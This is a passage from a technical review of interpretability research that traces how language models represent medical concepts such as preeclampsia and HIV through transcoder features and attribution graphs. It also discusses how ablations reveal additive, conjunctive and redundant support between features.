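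These scores are weak evidence of the supernodes' quality, because they depend on which features the method keeps and hardly at all on how it groups them. Features within a supernode did behave more similarly than features in groups formed by clustering, but the developer had not yet tested the supernodes with interventions.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues automate a different step, describing single features. Their method, WeightLens, describes a feature using tokens found from the fixed weights. In a comparison judged by a language model, covering about 250 features per layer, these descriptions were at least as clear as those based on the texts that activate the feature most strongly, and as good at predicting what activates it. They were worse at excluding texts that activate the feature for other reasons, probably because many features depend on context.

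CircuitLens handles context by showing the model that writes the description only the tokens that contributed to the feature's activation and the output tokens that the feature influenced. One layer-21 feature in Gemma 2 2B activates for the token "on" and certain verbs, which suggests little about its function, but its effects on the output show that it helps produce "the basis of" and "based on". Better descriptions of this kind would make it easier to group features into supernodes, but neither tool does this grouping.

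### From one prompt to a concept in general

Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. A graph for one discharge note shows what activated the kidney features in that note, but another note may activate them by a different route. In the probe-prompting experiments, about 64% of features carried over when the prompt named a different city. The overlap was 80–92% in early layers but only 0–50% in late ones, so the late-layer part of a circuit found on a single prompt is the least likely to generalise.

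The weights between features are the same for every prompt, but they do not directly give a general circuit because many of them are accidents of superposition. Training puts no pressure on the model to remove a weight between two features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues compared the weights of 1,000 features with their activity on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together.

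They therefore weight each connection by how the two features behave on real text:

adjusted weight(i → j) = fixed weight(i → j) × mean of z(i)z(j) / mean of z(j)

Suppose a "dialysis" feature is active at strength 1 on 100 tokens. A "kidney" feature is active at strength 2 on 50 of them. Its fixed weight is 0.8, so its adjusted weight is 0.8 × 100 / 100 = 0.8. A feature for insect larvae has a fixed weight of 1.2 but is never active on those tokens, so its adjusted weight is zero.

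The adjustment can also mislead. A feature for English prose that has an activation of 10 on all 100 tokens would get an adjusted weight of 1.0 from a fixed weight of only 0.1, and would rank above "kidney". A feature that reliably prevents "dialysis" from activating would get an adjusted weight of zero because the two are never active together, so the circuit would omit the suppression. Adjusted weights also depend on the collection of texts.

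Wilam (2026), in *CSP-Atlas*, looked for units that are active in every context where a concept appears. He ran 63,800 prompts through a small, sparse model with eight layers to study 106 Python concepts: 43 kinds of syntax, such as loops and imports, and 63 built-in objects, such as "print" and "list". Each prompt paired one kind of syntax with one object. For each kind of syntax, he kept the units that were active whichever object it was paired with, and he selected units for each object in the same way. The paper reports 1,276 pairs, which is fewer than half of the 2,709 possible combinations (43 × 63), although it describes them as exhaustive.

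A unit that is active in every loop may be responding only to the word "for". Wilam therefore also used code that contains the word without the concept, for example in a comment or quoted text, and calculated what share of a concept's units were inactive in that code. The table shows the result for layer 5 with the highest activity threshold.

| Concepts | Units active in every context | Units specific to the concept |
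|---|---|---|
| Six single-statement constructs, such as "import" and "break" | 16 | 10 (62.5%) |
| 18 other constructs with a keyword, such as "for" and "if" | 55 | 32 (58.2%) |
| 34 built-in objects | 36 | 0 |

The high percentages are based on few units (fewer than three per construct on average in the first row) and come from a favourable layer and setting. The average share across the settings Wilam tried was 1.6% to 9.9% for syntax and 0.3% to 2.4% for built-in objects.

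The units are single dimensions of the MLPs' output, not transcoder features. Wilam did not ablate any of them, so they may accompany a concept without contributing to it. The comparison with bare keywords would also work for medical concepts. Features active on "kidney" in discharge notes but not in recipes would be candidates for the clinical concept, and one could then trace their causes across many notes.

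## Circuits traced behind medical concepts

Each published trace of a medical concept covers a single prompt, and most end at a representation of a disease. The best-tested trace concerns preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that involves high blood pressure.

### A diagnosis that the prompt does not name

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in her upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. Haiku had to name the one other symptom worth asking about. Its most likely answer was "visual disturbances", followed by "proteinuria" (protein in the urine), and both are typical signs of preeclampsia.

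The prompt does not contain the word "preeclampsia", but several features for the condition were active. Some respond most strongly to the word itself, some to the condition's symptoms and others to any text that discusses it. The researchers merged these features into one supernode, so their simplified graph shows the inputs to the supernode as a whole but not to each feature.

Five groups of features for the patient's condition converge on this cluster. *Beyond Explainability*, an article in a radiology newsletter, describes which words in the prompt activate most of these groups, and Lindsey and colleagues rank the groups by how much they contribute.

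| Words in the prompt | Feature group | Contribution to the preeclampsia features |
|---|---|---|
| "32-year-old female at 30 weeks gestation" | Pregnancy | Strongest |
| "162/98 mmHg" | High blood pressure | Second strongest |
| "right upper quadrant" | Location of the pain | Weaker |
| "elevated liver enzymes" | Liver conditions | Weaker |
| "mild headache" | Headache | Weaker |

The order makes medical sense because preeclampsia is by definition a disorder of pregnancy with high blood pressure. But the largest contribution may not distinguish this patient from others, since pregnancy features are presumably just as active in a note about a healthy pregnancy, where the preeclampsia features should be inactive.

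Features for another possible diagnosis were active at the same time. They represent disorders of the biliary system (the gallbladder and bile ducts), such as cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. The gallbladder lies in the upper right abdomen, so the patient's pain fits both diagnoses.

The preeclampsia features contributed to features for other signs of the disease, including visual deficits and proteinuria, and these features raised the scores of the two most likely answers. The main path therefore runs from the symptoms in the prompt to a diagnosis, and then to a symptom the prompt does not mention.

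*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, emphasizes the middle step. It argues that if Haiku had merely repeated words that often occur together in medical texts, the edges should run straight from the prompt's words to "visual disturbances".

### What suppressing the diagnosis changed

Lindsey and colleagues tested the path by suppressing the preeclampsia features in Haiku itself. The features for the associated symptoms switched off, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which is common in cholecystitis and other biliary disorders.

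The drop in the symptom features is weak evidence by itself, because a direct edge is almost guaranteed to pass this kind of test. The change in the answer is stronger evidence, and the researchers consider effects on the output their most important validation. They also fixed the labels and supernodes before measuring any effects. Strong suppression can disrupt a model in many ways, but general disruption would be unlikely to produce a symptom of the disease that the graph had shown as the alternative.

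However, the experiment tested only the second half of the path, from the diagnosis to the answer. The researchers do not report suppressing the pregnancy or blood-pressure features and measuring the effect on the preeclampsia features, so the ranking of the causes rests on the graph alone. So does the role of the biliary features. They probably produced "decreased appetite" once the preeclampsia features were suppressed, but confirming this would require suppressing both groups together.

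Lindsey and colleagues call the patient's symptoms "textbook" and the case a proof of concept. They write that Haiku seems to use many heuristics in parallel on such medical prompts, some less clinically sound than others. Across all subjects, their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes.

### Three more patients

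Graphs for three other prompts, each requiring one further question or symptom as the answer, show how much trace quality can vary.

| Patient | Diagnosis features | Inputs that the researchers name | Start of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 35, with a sudden and unusually severe headache, nausea and dizziness | Subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) | Headache | "neck" (stiffness) |
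| Woman, 24, with a severe headache, confusion, fever, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light | Meningitis | Neck stiffness or pain | "rash" |
| Man, 45, with fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles | Heart failure | Swollen ankles or feet, shortness of breath | "chest" (pain) |
| The same man | Acute coronary syndrome | Only weak input from any listed symptom | "chest" (pain) |

In the first graph, features for symptoms of meningitis were also active, although meningitis was not a likely diagnosis. Part of their input came from the haemorrhage features. An edge can therefore lead from one disease to another that merely resembles it; bleeding around the brain and meningitis, for example, both cause a stiff neck.

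The 45-year-old man's case is the closest to a heart attack, since acute coronary syndrome is a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. The heart-failure features have sensible causes, but it is unclear what activated the features for acute coronary syndrome. The man has no chest pain, so weak input from his symptoms is not surprising in itself. The rest of the input may have come from many small contributions that pruning removed, from error nodes, or from features for heart disease in general.

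Asking about chest pain is a good choice here because the symptom is more typical of acute coronary syndrome than of heart failure. But Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether either that difference or the immediate danger of acute coronary syndrome influenced Haiku's answer. They describe no interventions for these three prompts.

### Adapting transcoders to a medical model

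Haiku is a general-purpose model, so these cases do not show how medical training changes a circuit. Tan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, compared Gemma 2 2B before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of texts. A transcoder imitates the MLPs of one model, and fine-tuning changes those MLPs, but training new transcoders for every fine-tuned model would take a lot of compute.

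Their solution begins with fine-tuning only the MLP weights, on 24,341 examples from three medical datasets, and leaving the attention weights unchanged. All the changed weights are then in the parts of the model that transcoders imitate. The attention scores can still change, however, because the altered MLPs write different vectors to the residual stream, from which the heads compute their scores.

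Fine-tuning that left the attention weights unchanged raised accuracy on a benchmark of uncommon patient cases from 50.79% to 52.27%, while fine-tuning all the weights lowered it to 50.06%. Tan and colleagues infer that the original attention weights already suit medical reasoning. The differences are small and reported without confidence intervals, so it is safer to conclude only that leaving attention unchanged did not reduce accuracy.

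They then trained the base model's transcoders further, first on the same medical examples and then with the usual transcoder loss on a sample of text. This took about 1 million tokens and 0.2 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. They estimate that training from scratch would take about 1 billion tokens and 210 hours, roughly a thousand times as much. But 1 million tokens would average only 41 per medical example, much less than a typical exam question with a patient history, so the 1 million figure may cover only part of the procedure.

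The theoretical argument for the shortcut assumes infinitely wide networks, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes that the MLP has the same design as the transcoder, including a ReLU activation function. Gemma 2's MLPs don't fit this assumption because each neuron multiplies two values computed from its input. The case for the adapted transcoders therefore depends on how well they perform.

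In replacement models, they did about as well as transcoders trained from scratch, or better. But the results for training from scratch come from Anthropic's 18-layer research model, and the others come from Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and different training data. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the model.

When Tan and colleagues put the base model's transcoders into the fine-tuned model without adapting them, the replacement model's most likely next token was almost never correct. They conclude that tracing a fine-tuned model with its base model's transcoders would give badly biased graphs. They may well be right, but they don't compare this result with the same transcoders in the base Gemma. If replacing all 26 MLPs already ruins the base model's predictions, fine-tuning is not the cause of the failure.

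### The HIV example, edge by edge

Tan and colleagues traced circuits in both models using the case of a patient with HIV who has fever, weight loss and thrush (a fungal infection). They called an edge directly from a symptom to a disease "pattern matching" and a chain through other medical concepts "multi-hop reasoning".

| Model | Edge | Medical relation |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Fever, weight loss and thrush → HIV | All three can be signs of HIV infection |
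| Base | Fever → flu | Flu causes fever |
| Base | Flu → pneumococcal infection | Flu can lead to pneumococcal pneumonia |
| Base | Pneumococcal infection → tuberculosis | Both can affect the lungs, but different bacteria cause them |
| Fine-tuned | Viruses and pathogens → opportunistic infections | Pathogens cause these infections |
| Fine-tuned | Opportunistic infections → immune deficiency | These infections mainly affect people with weak immune systems |
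| Fine-tuned | Immune deficiency → HIV | HIV weakens the immune system |

In the base model, the chain to tuberculosis outweighed the direct edges to HIV, and the model gave the wrong diagnosis. The fine-tuned model ranked HIV as the most probable diagnosis. Tan and colleagues describe this as a shift from superficial pattern matching towards genuine causal understanding.

That description is stronger than the edges justify. The edge from pneumococcal infection to tuberculosis may only reflect that the two diseases occur in similar texts, rather than a false belief about what causes tuberculosis. HIV causes immune deficiency, which permits opportunistic infections, and the chain in the fine-tuned model runs in the opposite direction. Diagnosis requires going from effects to causes, but learned associations between the concepts could produce the same chain. Tuberculosis is also a reasonable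 guess for a patient with fever and weight loss, although the thrush is the better clue to HIV.

Whether a path appears direct or multi-hop depends partly on the tool. Tan and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer, whereas cross-layer transcoders can make a long chain much shorter, as the Copenhagen example showed. Pruning can also remove an intermediate feature, and merging can hide one inside a supernode. The model may therefore take an intermediate step between "thrush" and "HIV" even if the graph shows a direct edge, and a chain of four supernodes may not correspond to four steps in the model.

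The two graphs also come from different transcoders. The supernode for viruses and pathogens appears only after fine-tuning, but by then the transcoders had been through medical training too, so some of the difference between the graphs may come from the transcoders rather than the model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) would make this easier to check, because it keeps the base model's MLPs in the graph and trains sparse features only for what fine-tuning changed. In its example, a model fine-tuned for reasoning interrupts a mathematical solution with the word "Wait", and the largest contributors to that word are adapter features that promote backtracking. In the HIV example, such a graph could show directly which edges pass through something fine-tuning added.

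### How much the HIV graphs establish

Tan and colleagues also report that fine-tuning increased the number of active features for correct reasoning and reduced the number for wrong reasoning. They identified both kinds by hand, from attribution graphs for ten selected samples. A feature counted as correct reasoning if it lay on a path the researchers judged medically correct. If the fine-tuned model gets more of the ten right, more of its features are likely to lie on such paths, so the count is partly another measure of whether its answers improved. Ten selected samples are also few for a model whose benchmark accuracy rose by only 1.48 percentage points.

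Tan and colleagues also had to judge which features to merge. They merged those that seemed similar in meaning, using labels produced in the same way as Neuronpedia's. Such labels can differ even for a single feature. On Neuronpedia, the layer-25 feature of Gemma 2 2B labelled "medical context" has a second automatic label, which is about records of doctors' visits and medical procedures. The feature might belong in a supernode for medicine or in one for a style of writing, depending on which label is used.

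The paper reports no ablation of the paths it traces, which is the main difference from the preeclampsia case. The equivalent experiment would be to suppress the "immune deficiency" features in the fine-tuned model. The probability of HIV should fall if the chain produces the diagnosis. If it stays the same, the chain may be a by-product, and the diagnosis may come mostly through direct edges from the symptoms. In the base model, suppressing "pneumococcal infection" should make tuberculosis less likely, and HIV might replace it.

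Removing the features in a traced circuit may not change the model's output. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes ablating transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B on a translation task. For some prompts, removing nearly all of the most active features left the output unchanged. The paper attributes this to some of the relevant information being in the transcoders' error. A graph can therefore contain plausible features while the answer depends on something that none of them represent.

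### Where in the network medical features are active

Tan and colleagues also measured how medical features are distributed across Gemma's layers. They used a trained classifier on 1,000 diagnostic questions to identify features tied to the input words and features unrelated to medicine. Medical features were most active in layers 1–8 and 20–25, and less active in layers 10–15, where their activity also varied more. Fine-tuning increased their activity overall, most noticeably in layers 7–9, 16 and 19–23.

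The researchers suggest that the middle layers do general-purpose processing. Medical features may instead be harder to recognise there, because many features in Gemma's middle layers depend on context. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could read disease chapters about equally well at nearly every depth of the models they studied, so a dip in labelled features does not necessarily mean that medical information is missing.

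*Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* maps where five models process patients' ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs, partly by removing layers and swapping activations between runs. In Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model than Gemma, the first half of the layers processed most medical knowledge. This agrees with Gemma's early peak but not obviously with its late one. The two results can both be correct, since features in late layers may help put an already chosen diagnosis into words, and a count of active features includes them.

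Fine-tuning also changed some diseases' activations more than others. Tan and colleagues compressed each layer's activations to two dimensions and measured how far each disease's average moved. Diabetes and cancer moved relatively little, while HIV, migraine and psoriasis moved further. The researchers attribute this to how often each disease appeared in the base model's training data, but they don't report those frequencies, and HIV is not rare in ordinary text.

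### When the answer is only a letter

In the preeclampsia case, the answer was itself a medical term, so tracing back from it soon reached medical features. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, found that multiple-choice questions were different. They gave three open models 60 patient descriptions and asked how urgently each patient needed care. The descriptions were the same whether the models answered in free text or with a letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to an emergency department).

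The researchers selected three medical SAE features per layer and tracked their activity across the prompt. The features were active on the patient description in both versions but inactive at the last token before the letter, so their direct contribution to each letter was zero. In both Gemma models, features that peaked on the multiple-choice instructions supplied more than 91% of the total absolute contribution from the active non-medical features.

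The models still appear to have used the patient description. Gemma 3 12B chose an acceptable answer letter in 81.7% of cases, compared with 71.7% in free text. A probe on activations from the patient description also predicted whether emergency care was appropriate, with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00 in both versions. The information was harder to read at the final token, but attention could still have carried some of it there in a form that the three features do not capture. The calculation also covers only direct effects on the output, not effects through later layers.

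A graph that starts from the letter "D" may therefore consist mostly of features for the question's format, which is another reason to trace back from the medical concept's features instead.

Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026), in *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, studied how a misleading hint affects a medical model. They told MedGemma-27B that most of its colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Across 1,273 exam questions, this hint turned 135 correct answers wrong. Ablating the SAE features that changed most corrected none of these answers. Subtracting the average change in the whole activation vector at layer 29 corrected 21.9% of them, and the model kept 91.2% of its correct answers on questions without the hint. The few features that change most can therefore be a poor guide to what causes the model's answer to a medical question. The study does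 not trace which earlier features produced the change.

Other work provides methods or tools but does not trace a disease concept through individual features. In a Brown University thesis, *Unveiling Biomedical Question Answering Pathways in Large Language Models*, Wang (2025) searched for circuits behind biomedical answers with automatic methods. These methods test or estimate the effect of changing a connection between two parts of the model. *MedGemma Circuit Tools* provides two transcoders for MedGemma-4B, trained on radiology reports to study why rephrasing a question can change the model's answer. Each has 20,480 features, of which 64 are active at a time. Training one of them used up to 820 million token positions (50,000 steps of 32 texts with 512 tokens each), hundreds of times the figure Tan and colleagues give for their adaptation.

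### Anatomy itself

No published study appears to have traced the upstream features of a cluster for organs, bones or other parts of the body. One candidate for such a trace is a transcoder feature in layer 25 of Gemma 3 27B, which Neuronpedia lists with the label "anatomical or technical terms". The label suggests that the feature may respond to technical terms in general, in which case the graph would include causes unrelated to the body.

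The disease cases are a useful comparison for anatomy when a text describes an organ without naming it. In a sentence about "the organ that filters the blood", several clues have to activate the kidney features together, much as pregnancy and high blood pressure activate the preeclampsia features. The comparison is weaker when the text contains the word "kidney", because the word's embedding may supply most of the input to those features. The disease cases provide no evidence about part-whole relations, such as whether features for "femur" and "rib" feed a common feature for bones.

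The preeclampsia graph would be a good place to start because it already includes features for pain location and liver conditions. Tracing back from the liver features would show whether they receive input from "right upper quadrant", the part of the abdomen that contains most of the liver, as well as from the word "liver". Suppressing the location features could then test that connection in the model itself.

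## How several upstream features support one concept together

An attribution graph shows how much each upstream feature contributes to a concept, but not what would happen if one of them were missing. In the preeclampsia graph, features for pregnancy, high blood pressure and three other findings all contribute to the diagnosis. Without one of them, the diagnosis might weaken, disappear or stay the same, depending on how the features combine.

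### Four kinds of joint support

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which several inputs can act on one node. They may **add up**, with each contributing a share. They may form a **conjunction**, in which the node needs all of them. Or they may be **redundant**, so that any one is enough. A feature can also support a concept through **inhibition**, by suppressing a rival.

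Addition, conjunction and redundancy differ in how the drops in activation from removing each part alone compare with the drop from removing all parts together. Suppose "filters blood" and "makes urine" each contribute 1 to the input of a "kidney" feature. If the contributions simply add up, the feature's activation is 2. In a conjunction, the feature also has a bias of −1. With redundancy, its activation stops rising at 1.

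| Support | Both present | One removed | Both removed | Sum of the two single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Conjunction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Redundancy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the conjunction, ablating either feature alone removes all of the activation, so adding the two effects counts the same loss twice. In the redundant case, as with the two "fracture" neurons described earlier, ablation causes a loss only when it removes both features.

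An upstream feature can also support a concept by inhibiting a competing one, and detecting this requires measuring both concepts. Suppose a preeclampsia feature is active at 2 and a gallbladder-disease feature at 1, and the only effect of a "high blood pressure" feature is to lower the gallbladder-disease feature by 0.8. Removing the blood pressure feature leaves preeclampsia at 2 but raises gallbladder disease to 1.8, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to 0.2. An experimenter who records only the preeclampsia feature would wrongly conclude that blood pressure is irrelevant.

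Much of the research on joint support uses a task known as indirect object identification. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) describes attention heads that promote the right name and others that suppress the signal of the repeated name, "John". Munigety measures the difference between the two names' scores, which reflects both effects.

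### Removing U1, U2 and U3

The invented anatomical cluster from the worked example has two features, "organs" and "bones and joints", each with a threshold of 1. Setting the three upstream features to zero, alone and in combination, gives the following activations.

| Removed | "Organs" | "Bones and joints" | Cluster total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 | – |
| U1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
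| U2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| U3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| U1 and U2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| U1 and U3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| U2 and U3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |

The losses from removing each upstream feature alone add up to 3.5, although the cluster's total activation is only 2.1. The sum is larger because the thresholds make the upstream features jointly necessary. Without U1, the input to "organs" falls to 0.7 and the feature switches off, so it loses its full activation of 1.5. Removing U2 or U3 also reduces the activation of "organs", so the sum counts part of that activation more than once.

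The features also rank differently by loss than by contribution. U3 contributes 1.2 to the cluster and U2 contributes 0.9, but removing either causes a loss of 0.9. Most of U3's contribution goes to "bones and joints", which can't lose more than its activation of 0.6.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use a standard formula for how far two parts depart from simple addition:

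interaction(A, B) = loss without both − loss without A − loss without B

For U1 and U2, the interaction is 2.1 − 1.7 − 0.9 = −0.5, and it is the same for the other two pairs. When losses are measured this way, a negative interaction suggests conjunction, zero suggests addition, and a positive one suggests redundancy. The interaction also shows how much the loss from removing one part changes when the other is already missing. Removing U2 normally causes a loss of 0.9, but only 0.4 if U1 is already missing.

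A feature can combine several kinds of support. The "bones and joints" feature is active when U3 occurs with U1 or U2, but not when U3 occurs alone. If we consider only whether the feature is on or off, U3 is necessary, while U1 and U2 are redundant with each other. But removing U1 lowers the feature's activation strength by 0.2, removing U2 lowers it by 0.5, and removing both lowers it by 0.6. The separate losses add up to 0.7, which is more than the joint loss, so by this measure U1 and U2 look slightly conjunctive. Researchers who claim that two causes are redundant should therefore state what they measured.

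The word "redundancy" can mislead. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studies a model of gene activity in cells, not a language model. It cites an earlier study of 20 pairs of related SAE features, in which removing both features always had less effect than the sum of removing each, with a median "redundancy ratio" of 0.74. If the ratio is the joint effect divided by that sum, the U1–U3 example has a ratio of 2.1 / 3.5 = 0.6, so it would count as even more redundant, although removing any one of its features clearly weakens the cluster. The biological result may mean only that both features in a pair drive the same later features, not that either could replace the other.

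The preeclampsia features probably require both the pregnancy features and the high blood pressure features. Suppressing each group separately and then both together would test this.

### Why single ablations miss redundant causes

In a redundant version of the example, each of the three upstream features contributes 2.0 to the cluster, but the next layer passes on at most 2.1. A ReLU feature has no upper limit, so something else must impose the cap, such as a second unit that subtracts everything above 2.1.

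| Upstream features left | Total contribution | Passed on | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 6.0 | 2.1 | – |
| Two | 4.0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| One | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |

Removing the features one at a time has no effect, so an experimenter would find no cause for the cluster. Removing them in pairs has an effect of only 0.1. The attribution graph would do better, since it would show all three contributions of 2.0. But it would show the same contributions if they simply added up without a cap.

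Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since three features have seven combinations and twenty have more than a million. Chen and colleagues propose a check that requires less computation. In addition to the usual intervention, which starts from the original text and removes a cause, they start from an altered text that lacks the causes and restore one of them. In the redundant example, restoring U1 alone brings back 2.0 of the 2.1. In the original example, restoring U1 alone brings back 0.8, and restoring U2 or U3 alone brings back nothing. Restoration is thus good at finding the redundant causes that removal misses, but it misses conjunctions, which removal is good at finding.

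Chen and colleagues applied both interventions, removal and restoration, to GPT-2 small. They classed connections found only by removal as conjunctive, those found only by restoration as redundant, and those found by both as additive. They then removed one or two connections into the same node. Removing two conjunctive connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one redundant connection did little damage, and removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one. These results are reassuring but not fully independent evidence, because the researchers had already used the effects of removal to sort the connections. The sorting also misclassifies additive connections if one search keeps many more connections than the other.

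The redundant connections came almost entirely from components with the same function, while the conjunctive ones usually came from components with different functions. This fits the medical examples, where two features for kidney failure might replace each other, but a pregnancy feature could hardly replace one for high blood pressure.

Missed redundancy also makes circuits vary between runs of the same search. If either of two redundant connections is enough, chance can decide which one the search keeps. When one search method used removal alone, its 1,000-connection circuits differed between runs by about 90 more connections than circuits from the combined method.

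In an early ablation study of GPT-2 small, a researcher placed an SAE at each of the model's 12 layers, ablated every feature in turn on one short text, and recorded the effect on features in the next layer. For the text "Copyright (C", the strongest effects formed four paths, which seemed to concern parentheses, words beginning with C, and acronyms. When the researcher varied the strength of one feature, a feature in the next layer responded almost linearly except for a single jump, much as one would expect if contributions add up and then cross a threshold.

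Ablating these paths changed the predictions for similar texts in the expected direction. But when the researcher kept only the features on the paths and ablated all the others, the output became useless. Many weak or redundant features may have contributed without appearing among the strongest single effects. Ablating nearly all the features also puts the model in a state it never normally reaches, so the failure doesn't show how much the ablated features contributed.

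### Removing many features at once

Joint ablation can reveal redundancy that ablating one feature at a time misses, but its results depend on which features the experimenter removes. Munigety trained an SAE on GPT-2 small and found features that respond to particular names. The model normally scored the right name 3.73 points above the wrong one. Ablating one name feature reduced this lead by about 0.7 points, but ablating fifteen together still left the model preferring the right name on 98% of prompts.

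Munigety concludes that such features contribute without being necessary, and argues that this is typical of real language models, but results from one small model on one task can't establish that. The fifteen features also respond to different names, so most of them probably matter little on any one prompt. They account for only 31% of the variance in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the whole SAE, so much of the information about the names could lie outside them. The 98% figure measures only whether the right name is ahead, so a lead that falls from 3.7 to 0.1 would still count as a correct answer.

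*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) found much larger effects for features involved in learning a task from examples in the prompt. On one task, ablating nine of these features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine control features that were active about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Across twelve combinations of task and SAE, the drop from ablating the task-learning features ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points.

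A large loss when the features are ablated together shows that the group matters, but not how its members work together. Nine features could give the same joint result whether each supplies a ninth of the effect or they can all replace each other. Researchers also need to ablate each feature individually to tell these cases apart.

One way to choose a group is to collect features that are active together. In the translation task of *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, this produced groups that affected the output for only seven words, including "dog", "run" and "love".

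### How later layers compensate

In the redundant example, all three features were active from the start, but a language model may also contain parts that do little until another part fails. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 factual prompts to compare two measures for each layer. The direct effect is what the layer's output itself adds to the score of the most likely next word. The total effect is how far that score falls when the experimenter replaces the layer's output and lets all later layers react.

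The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though later layers also lose the information they would have received. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

When one attention layer was removed, later layers partly made up for it in two ways. A later attention layer sometimes added more to the score of the leading word than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower that score, also lowered it less. Suppose the removed layer had added 2.0 to the score of "kidney". If a later attention layer adds 0.9 more and the MLPs subtract 0.5 less, the score falls by 0.6 instead of 2.0.

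Only the first of these is a backup. The MLPs suppress the score less when it is lower, but they hold no second copy of the kidney information. A small loss after ablation therefore does not prove that the model has redundant copies of a concept.

McGrath and colleagues measured whole layers and left open whether the effect also occurs for individual features. Their model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, so they ruled out dropout as the reason models learn to compensate. The cause remains unclear.

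In GPT-2 small, researchers have identified backup attention heads for the "Mary and John" task. Three main heads provide most of the boost to the right name. When they are removed, the name's lead falls only from 2.57 to 2.29 points, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the main heads but held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' response had helped preserve it. Removing the main heads and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

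Gong and colleagues prove that measuring each part of the intact model separately may not be enough to find a backup. A completely dormant backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activation and the same influence on the output, and removing either one may do no damage. They therefore remove the main parts first, then look for parts whose removal has become more damaging. This method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads, with similar damage to the model, did not reveal the backups, so the results depended on which heads were missing and not merely on the model being disturbed.

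Outside this well-known circuit, the evidence is weaker. The method's scores agreed with a separate measure of compensation in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires a known set of main parts to remove, and Gong and colleagues tested it on attention heads, not transcoder features. For the preeclampsia graph, one could suppress the pregnancy features and check whether other features became more important to the diagnosis. An attribution graph of the original prompt might omit these other features because their contributions could be close to zero before the suppression.

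Interventions on attribution graphs often hold attention scores fixed, which can also hide backups. A head that would otherwise compensate by attending to a different word can't do so, and the ablation appears more damaging than it would be in the freely running model.

### Copies and distributed codes

If removing any one unit has almost no effect but removing all of them has a noticeable one, the units may be copies of each other, or each may carry a small part of a larger pattern. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, tried to tell these two cases apart in a 12-layer, 125-million-parameter transformer designed to be easy to interpret. Many of its MLP units are built to compute a conjunction. Each of these calculates A × B, where A and B lie between 0 and 1 and measure how fully two conditions hold, so it is strongly active only if both do.

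Removing any one of these units typically had almost no effect, but removing all of them across the network raised the loss by 0.65, which nearly halves the typical probability of the correct next token. Oskin then removed the units of one layer and added back a simplified version of their combined output that used only r independent directions, where r is the rank. One direction is enough to restore the output of 180 units that all write multiples of the same vector, but units that write many different vectors need more than a few.

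| | Layer 0 | Layers 9–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Directions needed to restore most of the effect | 4 (restoring 95%) | About 256 |
| Units involved in each operation | About 180 near-copies | 15–40 units in combination |
| Correlation of the best single unit with the operation | Above 0.9 | 0.4–0.7 |

Oskin concludes that early layers repeat a few operations many times, while late layers spread each operation over a group of units that no single unit can replace. The evidence for this distributed code in late layers comes mainly from the low correlations with single units, because rank alone does not show whether a code is distributed. A layer with 256 unrelated concepts, each in its own unit, would also need 256 directions, while a single concept spread over 100 units that always act together would need only one direction.

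Those correlations depend on how one chooses the directions. A common method selects directions at right angles that capture as much variation as possible, and it can mix units with separate functions. Two independent units of equal strength could appear as two mixtures, each correlated at 0.71 with either unit. Some operations in late layers might therefore look more distributed than they are.

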